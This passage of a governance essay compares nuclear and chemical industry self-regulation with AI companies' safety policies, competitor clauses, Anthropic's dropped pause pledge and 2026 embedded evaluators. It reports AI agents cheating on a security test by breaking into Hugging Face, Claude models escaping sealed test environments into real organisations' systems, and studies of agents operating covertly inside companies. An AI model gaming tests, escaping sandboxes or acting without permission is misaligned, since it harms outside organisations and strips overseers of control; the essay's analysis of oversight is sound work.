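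Some independent evidence suggests that the *visibility of failure* matters. Responsible Care seems to have worked better at preventing accidents than at reducing emissions, even though the members and lack of penalties were the same for both. But accidents also cost a company more than emissions do, so managers may have been protecting their plants rather than their reputation.

Comparing the two main cases cannot show the separate effects of inspections, penalties and a regulator ready to act, because only the nuclear operators had all three and each depended on the others. Inspectors supplied the grades that the insurer used, and a warning to the NRC mattered because the NRC could close a plant. King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. Peach Bottom supports their proposal,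 since informed insiders had complained for more than two years before the regulator acted. But one badly run plant can't settle the question, and a utility that responded to a private warning would not have become a famous case.

Unlike the nuclear institute, the chemical association also lobbied for its members, a difference the usual list leaves out. Its original purpose was to protect them from harmful regulation. Oil executives told the oil spill commission that a similar conflict of interest had weakened safety standards in their industry, where the main lobby group also wrote the standards. They said the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator" of what companies already did. Without such a conflict, the nuclear institute may have found it easier to criticise a member.

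### Why companies complied

There is little evidence that social pressure changed executives' private reasoning, and the record at Peach Bottom suggests that it did not. In September 1987 the utility's chief operating officer told Pate that a consulting firm had found the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems began at head office, and that he had clearly told the utility so weeks earlier. When Austin forwarded Pate's letter in January 1988, he wrote that management accepted full responsibility, but also that the letter raised no new substantive issues. The utility was then seeking permission to restart the plant, so his statement that management accepted responsibility is weak evidence that its thinking had changed. The Three Mile Island accident may have persuaded more people than the institute did, because it showed every operator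 what could happen.

Companies behaved differently when others were watching, which suggests conformity. The early Climate Challenge members were the most visible and made the largest cuts. Responsible Care members signed the codes, but their emissions kept falling at the same rate as before, even though anyone could look up the figures in a government database. Publishing the data was evidently not enough. King and Lenox needed years of records and extensive statistical analysis to show that members were lagging, and few neighbours or customers would have done the same.

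Nuclear operators founded their institute together rather than following one admired company. Chemical makers didn't follow one either. King and Lenox thought that large chemical companies such as DuPont had enough at stake in the industry's reputation to join Responsible Care regardless of what others did. Other scholars, whom Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite, have suggested that companies which had already invested in safety promoted the program partly to impose costs on their competitors. If so, smaller companies had reason to suspect the motives of the companies promoting it. Nuclear operators largely avoided this problem because they weren't competing for customers.

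Rewards and threats explain much of why both industries adopted voluntary safety norms. Nuclear operators had to consider their insurance premiums and licences, and chemical companies wanted to avoid new laws. Foreign customers mattered too. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* (Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash, 2019) argues that pressure from importing countries supported the spread of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. However, a customer who checks only for membership gives a supplier a reason to join but no further reason to pollute less.

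## The spread of safety policies among AI companies

Since 2023, frontier AI companies have written their own safety policies and judged their own compliance, much as chemical companies did for years after Bhopal. They compete hard for customers, as chemical companies do, but they are few, like nuclear operators. Unlike nuclear operators, they started without anything like the nuclear industry's inspectors.

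By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a frontier safety policy, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

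### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A frontier safety policy is a set of if-then promises. The company first sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping somebody with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company then tests its models to see how close they are to the threshold, and promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model crosses it. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing the model, such as software that screens questions and answers for weapons content. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. In its first policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development and release if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

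The tests have turned out to be the weak point of these policies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

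### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, before any company had published such a policy, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight broader voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on their models, study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

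The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. They therefore knew from the start that a law might follow, and they also had a president's invitation.

The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do so from public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the government's wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

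| When the companies signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 per cent, and Apple the lowest. These averages all match the paper's table of individual scores.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, whether the average is the 17 per cent in the paper's abstract or the 22.9 per cent in its results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the table of scores gives it full marks but the text lists it among eleven companies with zero. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest average, at 34.4 per cent, with eight companies on zero. Red-teaming, the closest of the eight commitments to the testing in a frontier safety policy, averaged only 35 per cent.

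A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Companies have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since the description could help a thief. But a company that offers a reward has little reason to keep it secret, because nobody will claim a reward they haven't heard of. A high score, in turn, may not mean that the promise changed what a company did. Every company reported what its models can do, but they would probably have advertised that anyway, so this part of the promise had no depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

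The gap between the July and September groups resembles the one between early and late joiners among American electric utilities. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better suited the first group's business practices. The July group consisted of Inflection and the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The six averaged 74.4 per cent, while Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, less than the September group's average. So the gap may have more to do with being a large frontier developer than with signing early. Some signatories also had little to protect or report because they largely don't develop models.

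### From Anthropic to its rivals

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies built around capability thresholds, and Anthropic voluntarily published the first one on 19 September 2023. Anthropic wanted to force itself to finish safeguards before launching new models. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments might later turn it into law. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". This made it a norm-setter, a company that publicly follows a norm to get others to join. Argument probably mattered most at this first step because there was not yet a group of companies to conform to.

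OpenAI published its safety framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Anthropic credits its own example and says that both companies acted within a few months of its policy. OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Both companies were also under government scrutiny. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published in the same month as the second summit, in Seoul. Pressure from a rival or from a summit host would have produced the same document, so the dates don't show which one led the companies to publish.

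The hosts' influence was clearest at the Seoul summit, where the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. Signatories agreed to identify which capabilities would worry them and to plan what they would do if a model developed those capabilities. Three American and British developers already did this, and the commitments made it expected of companies in Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China as well.

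Ten of the sixteen signatories appear on GovAI's list of organisations that had published a policy by October 2025. The other six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them may not train models dangerous enough to need a policy. But signing a declaration at a summit takes far less work than writing a policy, which takes months and gives outsiders something to hold the company to, so symbolic adoption probably explains at least part of the shortfall.

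Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety policies in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and Google DeepMind published a revised one. All four had signed the Seoul commitments nine months earlier. The summit probably set the timetable, because companies acting separately on evidence about their own models would be unlikely to finish in the same month. The four companies can't have been trying mainly to please the American government, which refused to sign the Paris statement.

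### The Chinese companies' pledges

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. Seven months later, in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of promises called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

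If Singer is right, Chinese companies adopted much of the norm but declined to do so in a foreign forum, and they took their cues from peers in China. Singer thinks this fits a pattern in which China introduces its own version of an idea shortly before it joins an international effort. For example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration.

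The expectation of future laws probably influenced companies more in China than elsewhere. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and recommendations and a pledge it had drafted in 2019 and 2020 had become the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably expect the promises to become rules, and few Chinese companies would want to refuse a pledge backed by a ministry.

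The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul one on data security and on models that anyone may download and modify. But it has no provision for companies to set red lines, which are the central element of a frontier safety policy. Singer suggests that the government did not want to appear to restrain an industry it relied on for economic growth. Shanghai AI Lab, a research laboratory, is the only organisation from mainland China on GovAI's list from October 2025.

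### Clauses about competitors

Most safety policies involve some judgement about marginal risk, which is the danger that a model adds to what exists already. A model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds very little. But at least six of the thirteen organisations also allow for a comparison with other companies' models, and some say they may relax their safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues collected the clauses:

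| Company | When the clause appeared | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024, after a much narrower version in 2023 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, partly removed that September | Applying weaker security to a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
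| Meta | February 2025 | Treating a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Counting only the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Counting only the help a model gives beyond other public research and tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

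Anthropic's original version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. OpenAI attached more conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

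The argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a company that refuses the same help may lose time, money and customers without making anybody safer.

Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely know this. It would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not add to the danger. Companies struggle to judge how capable even their own models are, and they keep many of their safeguards secret. Whether relaxing safeguards adds to the danger depends on how criminals behave. They may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may get further by using two models together.

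The argument also holds only for deliberate misuse, and only in some cases. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second chatbot with the same fault reaches more people. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent, so a company can't use the first model's risk to justify adding the second.

Small increases in risk also compound. Suppose Tarnfield, the invented company from earlier, relaxes a safeguard and raises the total risk by a tenth, which it considers negligible. If its six rivals then do the same, one after another, the total risk becomes 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, times what it was, without anyone breaking a promise. The least careful company can also start a much faster decline, since every clause of this kind lets others relax their safeguards in response to its behaviour. OpenAI's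 promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's does little to limit the damage if the rival has almost none.

Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. An airline could not persuade a regulator to relax its maintenance rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. Williams and colleagues also compare the companies to a series of asbestos mine owners who each exposed the same worker. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

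The escape clauses spread much as the policies had, with Anthropic adding one first and Google DeepMind and OpenAI doing so within six months. The other two may not have copied Anthropic, since METR had suggested wording for such a clause and Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's 2026 revision, had publicly recommended one in September 2024. All the companies also faced the same competition.

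### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes Anthropic's existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, while security strong enough to keep out government-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry.

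Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this had not happened yet. In an accompanying post, it added that the test results were too ambiguous to convince anyone else, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

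A fourth reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such a declaration could have forced the company into a pause or very expensive security work. Promises that attach such consequences to test results may lead companies to report them less honestly.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, a situation in which a pause would hurt the company most and which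 Anthropic thinks likely enough to prepare for. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the company removed the deepest part of its commitment.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, anticipated the complaints by pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always included language about competitors who didn't make similar commitments. He also admitted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it couldn't later abandon.

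Many people had understood the policy as a binding commitment. One critic, replying to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The critic argued that a promise isn't real if the company can rewrite it whenever it applies. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, and one complained that hardly anybody was mentioning the leaders' financial interest in keeping up with competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments and treated it as a question of trust. According to the LessWrong copy of that essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, remarked that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader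 there asked where Yudkowsky had expressed this disbelief beforehand.

Karnofsky reads the policy's text correctly, but the critics are right about what Anthropic let people believe. The company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it could keep the risk acceptable. The exception was in a footnote, so it was reasonable for readers to rely on the main text.

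Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the last option. They also valued the new public list of safety goals and the new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover some models the company uses only internally. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the reports. Outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic has heavily redacted the report on a "highly capable" model.

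They worried that other companies would cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without offering the extra reports. They wrote within weeks of the change and named no company that had done this. The spread of clauses about competitors in 2025 is better evidence of what might happen, because it shows that rivals will adopt an exception about as readily as they adopted the rule.

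### Whether standards rise or drift

Anthropic still claims some success for the race to the top. Rivals published similar policies, and some built software to block weapons questions, as Anthropic had. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues for the opposite tendency, applying a theory that sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was wearing away the seals in the shuttle's rockets. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, and nobody involved thought they were gambling with lives. Managers had once had to prove that a launch was safe, but by the night before the accident, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe.

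Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift in safety standards that preceded several famous disasters. The companies are under pressure to release models, they treat each release without a disaster as evidence that their tests work, and they write and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this self-enforcement to Boeing, whose employees did much of the official safety certification for the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. They acknowledge that their cases, all chosen from famous disasters, explain how standards drift but not how often drift ends in failure.

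Anthropic's policy is the oldest, and its list of revisions gives both arguments something to work with:

- In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the old schedule left too little time to improve the tests.
- In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help a state build weapons. It dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one.
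- On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its stricter security standard had to stop. Eight days later it announced that it was applying that standard for the first time.
- In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause and began publishing risk reports.

Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each relaxation. For the change in May 2025, it said that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons threat it had in mind came from large numbers of ordinary users. But in Vaughan's theory people always have plausible reasons, so the quality of Anthropic's reasons can't show whether the theory applies here. The timing of the May 2025 change looks bad, since the company loosened the standard just before having to meet it.

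However, the safeguards in force became stricter, the opposite of what the theory would predict. The company built better software for blocking weapons questions, and Williams and Freund found that the 2026 revision lowered none of the existing protections. In May 2025 the company also added safeguards to a model that it could not show to be safe, requiring proof of safety rather than proof of danger, as NASA once had.

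The burden of each safeguard seems to explain the pattern best. Anthropic kept the safeguards of 2025, which it says it could provide alone and at a reasonable cost. It withdrew promises about later safeguards that it expected to be ruinous or impossible to provide alone. Its new promise to match rivals' improvements covers only measures that Anthropic could adopt with no more effort than the rival, and does not require it to delay a release. A race to the top among competitors may therefore spread the easier precautions but not the harder ones. Stricter safeguards don't necessarily mean less danger, because the models have also become more capable.

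### What the law now covers

Governments have turned part of the norm into law. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 also provides for quarterly reports on such risks, according to Williams and Freund. A company covered by these laws could no longer simply delete its policy if a rival backed away from its own.

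A company could still write a weaker framework. As Anthropic describes them, these laws require companies to have a framework and publish it, which leaves much of the content to the company. Williams and colleagues read the European code as allowing a company to apply lighter security if models that anyone can download are just as dangerous, but could not tell whether the same goes for other safeguards. Anthropic now keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing them.

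### What moved the companies

*Private reasoning* probably changed least. No company has published an internal document showing that someone changed their view of the risks because of another company's policy. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act. It now says this mostly did not happen, and its admission is good evidence because it had a strong incentive to claim otherwise. The most likely exception is Anthropic's own early adoption of a safety policy, including METR's part in it.

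The timing of the later policies suggests that companies cared about outside attention, since they published them around summits. More companies also signed commitments than wrote a policy. Scores on the White House commitments may point the same way, since companies did much better at public reporting (64 per cent) than at protecting their model weights. This evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so any work kept private would have looked like work not done.

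The grounds for suspecting *imitation of one actor* are stronger here than in most of the earlier cases. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and the if-then structure is distinctive enough to recognise. But companies can copy a useful template without admiring its author, and a company that needed a policy for a summit may simply have used the one that existed. If rivals drop their own promises to pause after Anthropic's retreat, that could be evidence that admiration played a part. Even then, they might be responding to Anthropic's argument that nobody can provide the strongest safeguards alone, which would be new information to them whatever they thought of the company.

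*Expected law* influenced companies in 2023, when they made safety promises to the White House that were meant to hold until regulation arrived, and it had more influence in China. It can't fully explain what American companies did afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first policies after the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and the threat of federal regulation had receded. European rules were still on the way, however, and each of the three policies already allowed for comparison with what others had released.

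## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outsiders check from inside the company whether it was following its safety policies, and OpenAI promised the same within hours. OpenAI was adopting a norm set by a direct competitor for customers, staff and investors. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, on terms that many safety researchers thought fell well short of its promise.

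### What came before the pledge

Four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already let METR, the non-profit that had proposed the first safety policies, study their unreleased models that spring. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes out as it works, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. In its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet protect such an operation well against the company's security measures.

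The companies risked little by taking part. They could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements according to METR, but any company could have left silently before agreeing to release its information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a company could try out this kind of scrutiny without looking worse than a rival. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

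The summer's security incidents strengthened the case for closer scrutiny. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a computer-security test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, over three visits, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Visitors who depend on a company for records may not notice what is missing, which is a good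 reason to have outsiders there all the time.

Employees had meanwhile begun to organise. On 28 July more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement showed everyone in the industry that senior people at competing companies shared the same worry. It wasn't simply a case of staff putting pressure on management, since some of the bosses signed too.

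### Amodei's pledge and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said two things had convinced him. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. Second, he feared that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could cause catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

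Amodei's first proposal was that every frontier AI company should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also wanted companies, and later governments, to coordinate on a slower pace, and he saw the evaluators as the way to verify compliance. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same.

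Elon Musk of xAI replied about an hour after Amodei's post, Sam Altman of OpenAI after about two and a half hours, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine hours, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft the next day. These times come from the posts' identification numbers on X, which encode when each was posted. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, links to the posts.

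Altman made the clearest commitment, agreeing that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and saying OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no specific policy. The forum counts Hassabis's post among the industry's calls for embedded evaluators. Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

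On 18 September the forum set out what evaluators would need for their work to be credible:

- An evaluator should have no owner, paymaster or major business partner that could influence its findings. In particular, it should do no other significant business with the company it evaluates.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
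- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies should be able to redact only a few kinds of sensitive information, and only for a limited time.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives such a conflict.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

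More than 100 people signed at first and over 200 eventually did, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some worked for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all later reached agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI. These signatories stood to gain from good terms, but their experience also made them better judges of what an evaluator needs.

That same day Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The arrangement fitted the forum's conditions badly, because Anthropic was paying for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

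### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump used the one-page text to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". He called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no rules on how these outside reviews should work.

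Altman had promised employee-like access 17 days earlier, which was much more demanding than the Accord. An auditor who spends a week reading documents in a conference room might satisfy the Accord, but would not have employee-like access. The Accord also had little depth, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, for companies that already worked with outside evaluators. But it committed Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to some form of independent review, which Altman's promise could not do.

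### Disputes over publication and three dismissals

Companies and evaluators still had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, two people told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

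One of these people said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

OpenAI had also just fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In an 8 October post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was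 losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang feared that the remaining staff would learn to keep quiet.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account the next day. They said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said they had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors (the full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

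Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator something it needs to know may also be breaking a confidentiality rule, especially if the company hasn't yet decided what evaluators may see. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI later signed an agreement with METR, but the dismissals could still make employees more careful about what they tell METR.

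### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. They had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. It also created two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

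OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that study the behaviour of AI models: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The table compares these four agreements with the one between METR and Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Duration | Access | Control over publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Internal systems and staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | METR takes no funding from AI companies |
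| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Agreed models, data and records; staff whom OpenAI approves | Apollo writes its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some | Unclear |
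| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | Unclear | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR takes no funding from AI companies |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unclear | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Unclear |

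In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend.

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the forum's conditions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team there works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The main exception is that Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will try to share them when they are important enough.

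Critics doubted that even this arrangement was enough. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He added that banks have much larger teams of examiners and decades of practice (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. OpenAI also chose METR, so it evidently did not consider these ties disqualifying.

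OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Its terms with Apollo are the best documented, and they show how a company can limit an evaluator without vetoing its report. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide anything merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo can't access the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

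Engineers may also find it hard to reach Apollo. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

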